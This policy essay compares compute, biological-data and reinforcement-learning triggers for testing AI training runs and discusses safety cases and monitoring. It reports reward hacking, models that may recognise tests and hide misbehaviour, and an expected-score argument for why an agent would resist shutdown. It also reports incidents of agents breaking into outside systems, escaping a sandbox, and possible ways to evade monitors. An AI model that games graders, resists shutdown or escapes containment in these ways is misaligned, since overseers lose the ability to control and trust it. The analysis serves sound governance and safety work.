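Another option is to keep the threshold and adjust the measurement. "Effective compute" corrects for efficiency much as economists correct prices for inflation. If efficiency triples every year, a run of 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 2025 is equivalent to 3.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP at 2023 efficiency. But Pistillo and colleagues note that there is no agreed way to calculate the correction. Efficiency may improve faster at one task than at another, so the result depends on the choice of benchmark. Estimates of the improvement range from 3 to 60 times a year, so the correction could cause more disagreement than it resolves.

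### Is compute a good guide to danger?

Even an up-to-date threshold would be only a rough guide to risk. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) summarises the computer scientist Sara Hooker's argument that the relationship between training compute and risk is unstable, and that more compute does not always mean more risk. This is partly because a model's abilities also depend on what happens after the main training run.

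Pistillo and colleagues report that improvements made after training, such as fine-tuning, can improve a model as much as multiplying its training compute by 5 to 30, often at little cost. With such improvements, the 70-billion-weight model could perform like one trained with between 3.2 × 10²⁵ and 1.9 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Its training compute would still be below the European threshold, but it might outperform models above the American one. Small specialised models can also be dangerous. For this reason, President Biden's 2023 executive order, which President Trump later revoked, used a threshold of only 10²³ FLOP for models trained mainly on biological sequence data.

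Models can also gain ability by using more compute when they run. A reasoning model writes out many intermediate steps before it answers, and a developer can also have a model produce hundreds of answers and pick the best. Ansari suggests that an ability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP of training in a model that answers immediately might take only 10²⁴ in one that does this extra work. His numbers are illustrative rather than measured, but the general effect is well supported. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) reports that differences between leading models often become clearer when each model has a large computing budget during the test. Epoch AI did not use benchmark scores to estimate the training compute of OpenAI's o1 and other reasoning models, because the usual relationship between scores and training compute may not hold for these models.

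None of the thresholds Ansari examined in Europe, the United States and Britain accounted for computing during use. Barnett argues that a model that becomes dangerous only with an enormous amount of extra computing may need a large cluster that authorities already watch, which would limit the problem. Such monitoring would not help if the extra amount were modest, or if the computing were spread over thousands of ordinary customers' accounts.

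Defenders of compute thresholds accept much of this criticism. Pistillo and colleagues describe a threshold as "a filter and a trigger for further scrutiny", and the European Commission concedes that compute is an imperfect proxy but considers it the most suitable one at present. A threshold used this way only has to select models for testing, and the tests can then clear the harmless ones. The Commission gives the example of a speech-transcription model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP. The model exceeds the compute threshold for a general-purpose model but doesn't count as one because it can only transcribe speech.

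This defence works for harmless models above the threshold, which lose only the time and money spent on testing, but not for dangerous models below it, which nobody tests. A threshold that serves as a filter should therefore be well below the level at which regulators expect danger. To leave room for a 30-fold improvement after training, a regulator worried about models trained with 10²⁶ FLOP would have to start testing at about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. That would include the 70-billion-weight model and too many others for lengthy tests with human volunteers. Some proposals therefore set different requirements for models of different sizes. The Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024, a draft by the Center for AI Policy, would have required registration and benchmark tests for smaller models, and a safety plan and a permit for the largest.

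### Using capability as the trigger

A gate could instead apply to any model that shows a dangerous ability, whatever its size. President Trump's order of June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), takes this approach for hacking. It directs agencies to develop a classified process for benchmarking AI models' cyber abilities and to determine the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The Director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, after consulting other officials. The order contains no compute threshold, and developers' participation is voluntary.

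A capability trigger could cover a small, efficient model that compute thresholds would miss, and it doesn't become outdated as training gets cheaper. Keeping the benchmark secret also makes it harder for a developer to train a model to score just below the trigger level. But a developer can't calculate in advance whether a planned model will qualify, and outsiders can't check whether officials apply the standard consistently. This particular trigger covers only cyber abilities, so a model that could help with biological weapons but not hacking would not qualify.

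Using test results to decide which models to test is also circular. Under the June order, the choice depends on developers coming forward. A mandatory version would need to examine every model or find an easier way to select them, and compute is the obvious candidate.

European law already combines a compute threshold with a capability criterion. A model poses systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", and training it with more than 10²⁵ FLOP only creates a presumption that it does. A developer can contest the presumption, and the European Commission can designate a model below the threshold if it meets other criteria. This corrects errors in both directions, provided that officials notice small but dangerous models in time. Designating a finished model would be too late for a gate that keeps weights encrypted from the start of a run. The chips would have to be configured before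 the first training step, so the trigger would have to be the planned compute or something else known in advance, such as the kind of data or the training method.

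## Biological data as a trigger

The use of training data type as a trigger is most developed in biology. Biological sequence data record the order of the chemical units in DNA, RNA or proteins. DNA is written with four letters, one for each kind of base, and proteins with about twenty, one for each kind of amino acid.

### Genome and protein models

A model can learn from such strings much as a language model learns from text. *The time window before biological AI spreads* (Benjamin Trump, Groff-Vindman and Cummings, 2026) describes how Evo 2, a genome model, learned to predict the next base over about 9 trillion base pairs of DNA from all domains of life. Natural selection removes many sequences that don't work, so a mutation that the model gives a low probability is more likely to be harmful. Researchers can use these probabilities to estimate what a change in a gene will do.

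Protein models often learn by predicting hidden amino acids in a protein from the rest of its sequence. ESM3 learned this way from hundreds of millions of proteins, and it can also propose new ones. *Tools For Building Artificial Biological Nanostructures* reports that researchers used ESM3 to design a fluorescent protein that shared only 58% of its sequence with its closest known relative, and the protein still glowed when they made it.

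Neither model is a chatbot. The main worry about chatbots and biological weapons is that a novice could do what an expert already can, whereas the worry about specialised models is that they could help an expert do something new. Jaime Yassif, a biosecurity specialist writing for the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), warns that specialised models could soon make it possible to design pathogens more dangerous than any found in nature. She also expects specialised models to merge with language models, which would make them much easier for non-experts to use.

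A biological model's capabilities depend heavily on the sequences it was trained on. The makers of Evo 2 left out the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the organisms whose cells have a nucleus, including humans. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke et al., 2026) reports that the model then did poorly on prediction tasks involving human viruses. ESM3 also did noticeably worse on virus benchmarks when its makers excluded viral proteins. According to *Protein Set Transformer*, the open version of ESM3 was trained without viral sequences or select agents, the pathogens and toxins that US law controls most tightly. Later fine-tuning can restore some of the lost capability.

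### The reporting line of 2023

*Executive Order 14110*, which President Biden signed in October 2023, required developers to report any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. For models trained on "primarily biological sequence data", the threshold was a thousand times lower, at 10²³. Both thresholds were provisional, to be used until the Secretary of Commerce defined others.

The order required companies to disclose their training plans, who held the weights, how they protected them, and the results of safety tests, including any on biological weapons. No result could stop a run or a release, so this was a reporting duty and not a gate. It was also unclear whether the duty covered specialised biological models. It applied to developers of "dual-use foundation models", defined as models that were trained on broad data, had at least tens of billions of weights, and could be used in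 many contexts. A specialised genome model might meet none of these conditions. But the provisional thresholds applied to "any model", and Epoch AI's *Biological Sequence Models in the Context of the AI Directives* treats the biological threshold as a separate category.

The leading biological models would have been well above the biological threshold of 10²³ FLOP. The largest version of Evo 2 has 40 billion weights, so one pass through its data takes about 6 × (40 × 10⁹) × (9 × 10¹²) = 2.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. EvolutionaryScale put the largest version of its ESM3 model at about 10²⁴ FLOP. These figures are ten to twenty times the biological threshold, but far below the general American and European ones. Even a model with 1.9 billion weights would have reached the biological threshold if trained on the same data as Evo 2.

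However, the rule treated all sequences alike, whether they came from wheat or viruses. It would have covered Evo 2, whose developers had removed the most worrying data from its training set, but missed a much smaller model trained only on such data.

President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. His June 2026 order on cyber abilities lets developers voluntarily give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before release. His November 2025 order set up the Genesis Mission, a federal programme to train AI on government scientific data. Under that order, the Department of Energy must vet outside collaborators and set uniform rules for their access to data, according to Morrison Foerster's *Executive Order Establishes “Genesis Mission” to Accelerate AI-Driven Scientific Discovery*. Neither order restores the duty to report biological models. The August 2026 editorial *Artificial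 Intelligence and the Future of Biosecurity* notes that most working biosecurity rules still apply to lists of named pathogens and sequences, not to what a model can do.

### When is a model mainly biological?

The 2023 order did not define "primarily". Suppose Arden, the fictional company, trains a 40-billion-weight model on 9 trillion base pairs of DNA. The model is clearly above the biological threshold. If Arden keeps all the DNA and adds 10 trillion tokens of ordinary text, DNA makes up only 47% of the data. The run now takes 4.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about twice as much as before, but Arden can argue that the general threshold of 10²⁶ applies and that it has nothing to report.

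A general language model trained on the scientific literature is even further from being "primarily" biological. Papers about viruses are text, not sequence data, and any sequences printed in them are a tiny share of the training data. Such a model could contain a great deal of virology knowledge and still be classed as an ordinary model.

In his talk, Dalrymple spoke more broadly of requiring tests for runs whose training data "involves" biological sequence. Taken literally, this covers almost every model trained on web pages, since some pages contain sequences. A threshold based on the amount of sequence data, rather than its share, would avoid both problems, because Arden could not get below it by adding text and a few stray sequences would not reach it.

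The regulator would still have to decide which sequences count. *Protein Set Transformer* describes a model trained entirely on viruses. Its developers judged its risk to be low, and only 0.2% of the viruses in its training data infect humans, while 1% infect mammals. The risk assessment is the developers' own, but it suggests that a rule covering all viral data could apply to many harmless models. A rule restricted to human viruses would need somebody to inspect the data, because counting chips can verify how much compute a run used but not what data the model was trained on.

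### Testing, filtering and controlling access

A regulator worried about biological data can require tests for every training run that uses such data, as Dalrymple suggests. Alternatively, developers can remove hazardous data before training, or the institutions that hold the data can control who obtains it.

Of mandatory tests, data filtering and access controls, only mandatory tests are an evaluation gate. They let scientists keep using the data, but they protect the public only as well as they detect danger. Filtering makes a model less dangerous even if the tests are poor, but it doesn't stop a developer who chooses not to filter. Access controls can stop that developer, even in a country without a gate, if the data are not already public.

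Yassif thinks that redacting published data would probably be futile and could harm research and public health systems that rely on them. She would focus instead on the very large datasets that laboratories will produce in the coming years, because most of the data for future biological models do not exist yet. *Importance of Data in AI-Enabled Biological Models* (2026), a summary of work by the US National Academies, similarly reports that high-quality datasets are scarce outside a few areas such as protein sequences and structures.

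### The Deep Ignorance experiment

The most detailed public test of filtering used text rather than biological sequences. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested whether removing text about a hazardous subject from a language model's training data would make the model harder to turn into a dangerous one. They trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens. By the usual formula, each took about 2.3 × 10²² FLOP, which would have put it below even the biological threshold.

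The filter had two stages. The first flagged documents containing at least two terms from a list of keywords associated with biological threats. In the second, a small classifier classified the flagged documents by whether they were really about the subject. More than 91% of the documents were not flagged and skipped the second stage. Filtering took less than 1% of the compute used for training.

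The team compared an unfiltered model with two filtered ones. For the stricter version, they skipped the classifier and deleted every document the keywords had flagged, which was 8.42% of the documents in the main phase of training and 9.36% in a shorter final phase. The other version used the classifier in the final phase, which removed 4.96% of the documents there. All the models trained on the same number of tokens, so the filtered ones repeated a little of their data.

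O'Brien and colleagues tested the filtered models with questions on biology that is related to weapons but harmless in itself. They removed questions that other models could answer from the answer choices alone, since always choosing the longest answer would have scored 46% on the original test. The filtered models did no better than chance when they had to assess each answer separately. On ordinary multiple-choice questions they did worse than the unfiltered model, as intended, but circuit breaking, a rival method that disrupts a finished model's processing of harmful material, suppressed the knowledge further. The team found that the filtered models lost no ability on unrelated subjects.

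Filtering held up best when the team tried to undo the safeguards. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of related text, more than ten times what earlier safeguards withstood. Further training on unrelated encyclopaedia articles quickly defeated circuit breaking but had no effect on filtering. This resistance is a clear advantage for open-weight models, since earlier ways of removing knowledge were easy to undo.

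The experiment does not show that a filtered model is safe to publish. The filtered models could still use hazardous information if somebody supplied it, and none of the defences withstood a combination of attacks. The models were also small, handled only text and had not been trained as chatbots or agents. O'Brien and colleagues concede that 10,000 steps is not much training for a determined attacker. They think good data may be harder to get than computing power, and if so, filtering works better when access controls keep the filtered material away from people who would train it back into the model.

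Filtering doesn't seem to work for every kind of harm. Studies that removed toxic text from training data found that the models were sometimes easier to manipulate. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering can remove precise knowledge, which comes from few documents, but not general tendencies such as willingness to comply with a harmful request. So a gatekeeper would still have to test a filtered model's behaviour.

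### Biosecurity data levels

*Biological data governance in an age of AI* (Bloomfield, Black and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) proposes grading biological data by how much it could contribute to dangerous abilities. The companion paper on securing pathogen data sets out five biosecurity data levels (BDLs) and a possible set of controls.

| Level | What a model could learn from the data | Proposed access |
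|---|---|---|
| BDL-0 | Anything not covered below | Open |
| BDL-1 | General patterns in viruses that infect eukaryotes | Managed access, with a record of use |
| BDL-2 | Traits of viruses that could cause pandemics in animals | Users must prove their identity |
| BDL-3 | Traits of viruses likely to infect humans | Approval for each use, in a secure environment |
| BDL-4 | Changes that make possible pandemic viruses more dangerous | Screening beforehand, in a secure environment |

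Most biological data would be at BDL-0. The scheme would restrict about 1%, according to an estimate in *Bioinfohazards*, The Cognitive Revolution's interview with co-author Jassi Pannu. An independent Pathogen Data Board would write the rules, which would apply only to new data and would bind private companies as well as government-funded scientists. Researchers would get decisions by a fixed deadline and could appeal.

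At the higher levels, researchers would send their code to a secure computing environment instead of downloading the data, and only checked results could leave. OpenSAFELY in England works this way for health records. Bloomfield and colleagues would bar people from exporting the weights of models trained on the most hazardous material, and suggest that the environment's operators could specify safety evaluations a model must pass before extraction. The data's level would trigger the evaluation requirement, and the environment would enforce it. No existing environment of this kind has been used for very large training runs, and Bloomfield and colleagues expect operators to need special computing clusters or help from large cloud companies.

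Bloomfield and colleagues write that researchers endorsed data controls in general after a conference on biotechnology, and that a smaller group then designed the five levels. Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) reported that more than 100 researchers had endorsed the framework itself. Bloomfield and colleagues call the levels a set of hypotheses. The scheme assumes that measurements of what a virus does are especially useful for training dangerous models, but some models already predict from sequences alone how well viruses will thrive. If that approach works generally, the boundaries between the levels are in the wrong places.

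Benjamin Trump and colleagues warn that controls on pathogen data could be too narrow, because large collections of genomes from unregulated organisms may also contribute to advanced abilities. They want testers to consider what a model could do with more data, as well as what it can do when tested. They would also replace a fixed delay before release with a list of tasks to finish, such as an audit or an update to the software that screens DNA orders, since assessing a biological model may take weeks or months.

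Other proposals focus on the model. *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026) describes a January 2026 NTI framework that would restrict access to biological AI tools according to their risk. Hanke and colleagues, whose work the August editorial discusses, propose a review of risks and benefits before anyone develops a new model.

### The cost to medicine and vaccine research

The data at the highest levels are also valuable to vaccine developers, who need to know how a virus enters cells and how its mutations evade antibodies. The 1% of data that the scheme would restrict could therefore be far more useful to them than that share suggests. The National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025) warns that the best AI models use all available data and that the main way to keep a hazardous subject out of a model is to exclude large amounts of data. *AI and the Future of Medical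 Countermeasures to Protect Against Biological Threats* describes a US Defense Department programme that uses AI to prepare libraries of possible treatments before an outbreak. Models trained without data on human viruses would be of little use for that.

Controlled access hinders research less than exclusion does, because approved scientists can still train on the data. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that online services could similarly filter a model's training data and then give trusted users a separate database of the missing knowledge. Yassif cites CEPI, which funds vaccine development, as a group that uses AI to speed up its work while managing access. Bloomfield and colleagues add that keeping a small amount of data secure would make it safer to publish models openly, so scientists who lost some access to data might gain access to more models.

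But approval takes time. The US National Institutes of Health already controls access to people's genetic data, and Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that its committees can take months and that scientists have found some decisions arbitrary. The deadlines and appeals they propose are meant to prevent both problems. Secure environments are also expensive, and small laboratories could afford them only if Congress paid for a shared one.

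Delay would matter most at the start of an epidemic. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026), by a writer who broadly supports the data levels, applies them to early 2020. Scientists shared the first genome of the coronavirus openly on 10 January, and within weeks laboratories around the world were studying how it attached to human cells. Moderna and BioNTech were using these data to design vaccines before the World Health Organization declared a pandemic in March. The genome itself would probably have been at BDL-1, where access is fairly easy, but many of the laboratory studies would have been at BDL-3 or BDL-4.

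The proposal in Science allows for this, since expert panels could lift restrictions during an outbreak. But in January 2020, such a panel would have had to decide before anyone knew how far the virus would spread, and perhaps without ever having met before. An automatic exception would be faster, but if it took effect only when a pandemic was declared, it would have come two months after the first genome was published.

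## Reinforcement learning as a trigger

A developer also knows its training method before a run begins. In his talk, Dalrymple named reinforcement learning (RL), along with biological data, as a possible reason to require tests. RL can give a model new abilities late in training, and the model may already run code and use other computers while it learns.

### From predicting text to completing tasks

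In pre-training, the model predicts each token of a text, and nobody acts on its predictions. The right answer at every position is the token that comes next in the text. Training reduces −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to that token.

RL on tasks with tools has no text to copy. Suppose Arden, the fictional company, wants its model to repair faulty computer programs. A common method works like this:

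1. The software gives the model a faulty program, a set of tests that a correct program would pass, and a sandbox (an isolated computer on which it can run commands).
2. The model writes some reasoning and a command. The software runs the command and shows the model the output, and the model continues from there, perhaps for hundreds of commands.
3. When the model stops, a grader scores the attempt: 1 if the program passes its tests and 0 if it doesn't.
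4. The software has the model attempt the task eight times. If two attempts succeed, the average score is 0.25, so the successes are 0.75 above average and the failures 0.25 below.
5. The software adjusts the weights to make every token in the successful attempts more likely and every token in the failed ones less likely, in proportion to these differences.

The score applies to the whole attempt, whatever method the model used. If one of the two successful attempts altered the tests instead of fixing the program, it still scores 0.75 above average, and training makes this kind of cheating more likely. Researchers call it reward hacking, and The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes it as common in RL. A trick that works on many tasks, such as ignoring an inconvenient restriction, can become a general tendency. Punishing it can make the problem worse.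 If the grader deducts points whenever the model's written reasoning mentions cheating, the best scores go to attempts that cheat without mentioning it.

RL can add abilities with relatively little compute because the model has already learned most of what it needs in pre-training. A model that repairs 2 programs in 100 already has some ability to repair programs, and RL can make its rare successes routine. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, describes an early example in *An Alien Mind* (2026). Results from 2023 convinced his team that it could scale up the training of reasoning models, unlocking pretrained models' capability to form their own chains of thought.

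Suppose Arden's model has 70 billion weights and makes 16 attempts at each of 10,000 tasks, writing 20,000 tokens per attempt. That is 3.2 billion tokens. At about eight operations per weight per token (two for writing and six for learning), the RL takes 1.8 × 10²¹ FLOP, or 0.03% of the 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP that pre-training took. A run a hundred times as long would still add less than 3%. Leading companies may spend a much larger share on RL, but even a small share can change what a model does.

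### The argument for a ban

Cohen, Kolt and colleagues, including the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, argue in *Regulating advanced artificial agents* (*Science*, 2024) that developers should not be permitted to build some long-term planning agents at all. Long-term planning agents choose plans according to how well the plans serve a goal over a long period. They include RL agents trained to collect reward over a long time.

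The first premise is that such an agent has an incentive to deceive people and escape their control. Suppose an agent earns one point a day and expects its owners to switch it off after 30 days. If it obeys, it collects 30 points. If it tries to prevent the shutdown, it has a 10% chance of running for 1,000 days and a 90% chance of being caught and switched off immediately, so its expected score is 100 points. An agent that maximises its expected score will therefore try to prevent the shutdown. If its task ended after one day whatever happened, it would gain nothing by preventing the shutdown.

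This reasoning applies to an agent that chooses whatever plan has the highest expected score. RL makes rewarded behaviour more common, but the result may be a collection of habits rather than a general pursuit of reward. Training can also weaken bad habits. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes hacking tests containing decoys, which gave a model the chance to attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving its task. With its usual safeguards switched off, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to reach the decoys in 56% of tests. Astra, a more capable successor, never tried. OpenAI credits several changes, including more careful grading during RL. The premise is plausible for the agents that Cohen and colleagues have in mind, but the decoy results suggest that more capable models don't always attempt such attacks more often.

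The second premise is that tests are unlikely to reveal these tendencies in a sufficiently capable agent. An agent that recognises a test can behave well until the test ends. A test realistic enough to fool the agent might have to give it a real opportunity to escape, which would make the test dangerous.

OpenAI has reported evidence both for and against relying on safety tests. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model, trained for long-running tasks, that failed in new ways during limited use by staff. OpenAI's existing tests had missed the problems. The company paused access, built new tests from the failures and added monitoring before restoring limited access. It then replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved, and reports that the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions and missed only minor ones.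 The decoy tests also revealed a dangerous tendency in Sol, but OpenAI designed them after its agents had attacked an outside company. The GPT-6 Astra system card acknowledges that models' awareness of being evaluated limits what its alignment tests can show.

A test that catches a model misbehaving shows only that this model wasn't capable enough to hide it. A later model that passes may be safer or just better at hiding misbehavior. Cohen and colleagues are therefore right that a pass becomes weaker evidence of safety as agents become more capable, but nobody has shown at what level of capability it becomes worthless.

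Cohen and colleagues conclude from these premises that developers should not be permitted to build sufficiently capable long-term planning agents and that governments should strictly control the resources needed to build them. The abstract also mentions mandatory reporting. Their conclusion also depends on the assumption that no other evidence could make up for the weakness of behavioural tests. Monitoring and containment might allow a developer to train an agent whose intentions nobody can verify, although both have failed in practice. Enforcing a ban would also require a way to recognise a "sufficiently capable" agent before anyone builds it. Controlling resources would help at first, but developers need fewer resources each year to reach a given level of ability.

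Dalrymple's suggestion that RL-trained models should have to pass tests is much milder than the position of Cohen and colleagues, who see the danger of long-term planning as a reason not to rely on tests. A government could combine the two approaches by requiring tests for ordinary agents and banning those above a certain level, much as Dalrymple's 2023 rules did with compute.

### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

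In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI immediately stopped its leading models from running in research clusters if they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It then gradually resumed these runs under stricter controls.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, announced that the company had also paused RL training for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. Staff used the time to strengthen the training environments, attack them to find weaknesses, and extend monitoring. OpenAI kept its largest planned RL run on hold longer while it gathered evidence from smaller ones.

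Astra was another reason for caution. On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) had said the company could not rule out that Astra had reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards during the development of any model at this level, even one the company does not plan to deploy. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested that OpenAI might be the first leading developer to commit to slowing work on its own model because of cyber concerns.

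The new monitoring covers all RL training and evaluations in which a model at least as capable as Sol uses tools. Detectors examine the model's internal activity at every token and pass suspicious cases to automated investigators, which review its actions and any available reasoning. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes. For the most serious alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The company estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computation used to run the monitored models.

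On 28 August, OpenAI restarted the large run under new safety and security requirements, though it reported a few days later that some smaller experimental runs were still on hold. OpenAI wrote the requirements itself and judged whether it had met them.

On 20 September, a research model in training used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. An agent reached a public chatbot service during a training task, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026, in Greek). The incident happened 23 days after the large run restarted, so the August requirements had not closed every gap in containment. OpenAI halted the training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days, according to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* from the Chinese technology site IT之家.

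That pause ended on 1 October, when OpenAI resumed RL training and internal use of its frontier models, according to the company, as quoted in the Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. Before resuming, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its research systems. The agents found previously unknown weaknesses and some ways onto the internet, and the company made repairs. It reported finding no route that agents could easily use while evading its monitors. Its leading models now train without live internet access.

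The public has little independent evidence that the repairs are sufficient. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), the research organisations METR and Redwood Research found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems in a pilot review earlier that year. Agents could have used one to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the two organisations that it had fixed all the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

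OpenAI has since made it faster to stop a run. IT之家 describes a system called Control Room that can cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop. But under the August procedure, detecting a serious problem and deciding how to respond could take an hour, so most of the delay would come before the order.

Anthropic also paused its higher-risk RL environments for several weeks, according to its August 2026 post *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. An environment is the set of tasks, tools and grader that a model trains in. Pausing by environment can stop the riskiest work while other RL continues, whereas OpenAI's August pause applied to all RL on a particular group of models. Anthropic also delayed pre-training of new advanced models by six weeks, but InfoCom, citing TechCrunch, reports that Anthropic said the delay was unrelated to any security incident.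 Axios notes that Anthropic had withdrawn an earlier commitment to pause training if a model's abilities exceeded the company's capacity to control them.

### Safety cases for training runs

On 28 September 2026, three days before its training resumed, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, in which it called for structured safety documentation before a developer continues any frontier RL run. Ideally the documentation would amount to a safety case, but OpenAI described that as an aspiration and acknowledged that a safety case for AI would be hard to make as rigorous as one for aviation or nuclear power.

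*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes safety cases as arguments about deployment in a given context, but *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) also applies them to development, including training and fine-tuning. For an RL run, the context is the environment the model will train in. The developer has to argue that this environment is secure enough both for the model at the start of the run and for whatever it becomes by the end.

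卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, gives a detailed account of the guidelines in Chinese. A safety case would cover three subjects:

- **Alignment training:** The developer must show how it will avoid rewarding bad behaviour. People and AI agents would check the training tasks and repair those that a model could pass by cheating. The developer would also track whether the model recognises when it is being tested. According to The Indian Express, there should be specific levels of this awareness at which the run may not proceed, and automated graders should not see the model's reasoning.
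- **Containment:** The developer must show that the sandboxes and the computers that host them can withstand attack. Teams would attack these systems repeatedly, using checkpoints from the run itself after first analysing the risk of doing so. The developer would store records of what the agents did in a form that nobody can alter.
- **Monitoring:** The developer must show that it can catch known kinds of misbehaviour, even at the cost of some false alarms. If nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time, the run should pause automatically.

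Someone from another team would write a dissenting report on the argument's weaknesses, and the training team would have to respond. Senior managers, such as the head of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, would then review the case, and any one of them could veto the run. The company would have a plan ready for pausing every affected run if new information undermined the case. It should also be able to trace where it has used a misaligned model's output, for example to train or grade another model, as IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* explains.

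Individual vetoes are a stronger safeguard than a majority vote. If three reviewers judge independently and each has a 40% chance of wrongly approving an unsafe run, a majority will approve it 35% of the time, but all three will approve it only 6% of the time. In practice, the reviewers would read the same document and work for the same company, so they could easily make the same mistake. The guidelines would give auditors enough access to check the evidence, but would give the vetoes to managers.

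Under the proposal, frontier RL triggers the gate, the safety case serves as the test, company rules enforce it, and managers decide what passes. The Indian Express points out that the guidelines cover only RL training, not deployment. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, said the company had introduced safety cases and now required a safety review before a model moved from research to use by staff, and again before release to outsiders.

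### Why a test before extraction comes too late

The model that got onto the internet in September was still in training. Encrypting its weights until it passed a test would not have prevented this, because a model can send messages to other computers without anyone copying its weights.

A gate before internal deployment would also have come too late. Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, reports that OpenAI introduced a mandatory alignment evaluation for Astra before staff could use it more broadly. By that stage, a model has usually spent a long time running code in RL. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which describes its risk procedures under Californian and European law, covers models deployed to outsiders but only some risks from models used internally. The main protection during training is therefore the company's own rules.

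A gate for RL with tools should therefore begin before the first task. Testing the model at that point reveals little about what it will be able to do after RL, so the gatekeeper would mainly have to judge the environment. The gatekeeper could have the most capable existing agents try to break out, as OpenAI did before resuming in October. But the new model may become more capable than those agents, so testers would need to repeat the attack with checkpoints during the run and stop training if one broke out. They would still need to test the finished model before extraction, because a run with no escapes can still produce a model that is dangerous in someone else's hands.

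### A narrower trigger than "uses RL"

Almost every leading model now goes through some RL, so a rule triggered by any use of RL would cover nearly all of them. It would treat a run that makes a chatbot more polite the same as one that teaches an agent to find software flaws. It would also be easy to evade. Arden could generate a hundred attempts at each task, keep the successful ones, and train the model to predict their text. Arden could call this ordinary fine-tuning, but it rewards success in much the same way as RL. Cohen and colleagues avoid this problem by defining their category by what the agent does, because they think the same incentives arise in long-term planning agents built without RL.

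| Possible trigger | Advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Any use of RL | Simple to state | Covers harmless runs and misses close substitutes |
| Tasks above a certain length | Aims at long-term planning | Short tasks can also teach cheating or hacking |
| Tasks with internet access | Aims at an obvious route to outside harm | Misses runs whose isolation fails |
| Tasks in which the model can run code | Covers most ways of acting on other computers | Includes many routine runs of weak models |

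The September incident is a reason not to make planned internet access the trigger, because the model gained access that the company had meant to block. Whether a model can run code is a better criterion, if the rule also considers the model's capability. OpenAI's monitoring rule already works roughly like this, since it covers tool use by models at or above the level of Sol. A regulator would need a public measure of capability instead of a comparison with one company's product.

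OpenAI has proposed basing shared capability limits on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, combined with other evaluations. But Pachocki concedes that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and misses improvements from step-by-step reasoning, one of the main things RL provides, according to InfoCom, citing TechCrunch. Perplexity could help classify a model at the end of pre-training, but not measure how much RL has improved it since. Training compute has a similar limitation, though a regulator could use it to exempt very small models.

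A workable rule might cover any training that uses scores of a model's own actions to change its weights, if those actions can include running code and the model is above a set level of compute or tested ability. This would include Arden's method of keeping only the successful attempts, but not a run that only adjusts a chatbot's tone. The rule should treat simulated tools like real ones, because a model can learn to attack computers in a simulation and use the skill elsewhere. It would still miss a model trained to imitate the text of another company's agent, since nobody would have scored the new model's own actions. The gate would have to cover that model based on its size or test results.

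## What passing an evaluation shows

A model may pass a hacking test because it is unable to carry out the attack, because safeguards stop an attack it could otherwise carry out, or because it doesn't attack even though it could and nothing stops it. Each of these explanations requires different evidence and supports a different decision.

### Three meanings of a pass

Suppose testers want to know whether Arden's newest model could break into another company's network. To show that it can't, they have to remove anything that might hold it back, by testing a version that doesn't refuse dangerous requests and giving it good tools, plenty of computing power and many attempts. If it still fails, the result applies wherever a copy ends up, including on a thief's computer, until somebody finds a way to improve the model.

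To show that safeguards hold, testers have to try to get past them in the model as customers will use it, with its refusals, filters and monitoring switched on. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a test of how readily a model attacks the computers around it while working on hacking tasks. This tendency can fall by a factor of more than 100 when the model runs in the ordinary ChatGPT software with its standard instructions. If an unprotected model attacked in 5% of tasks, a hundredfold reduction would still leave 500 attacks in a million tasks. Much of this protection is in software that a copy of the weights does not include, so the evidence can support offering the model as an online service but not publishing its weights.

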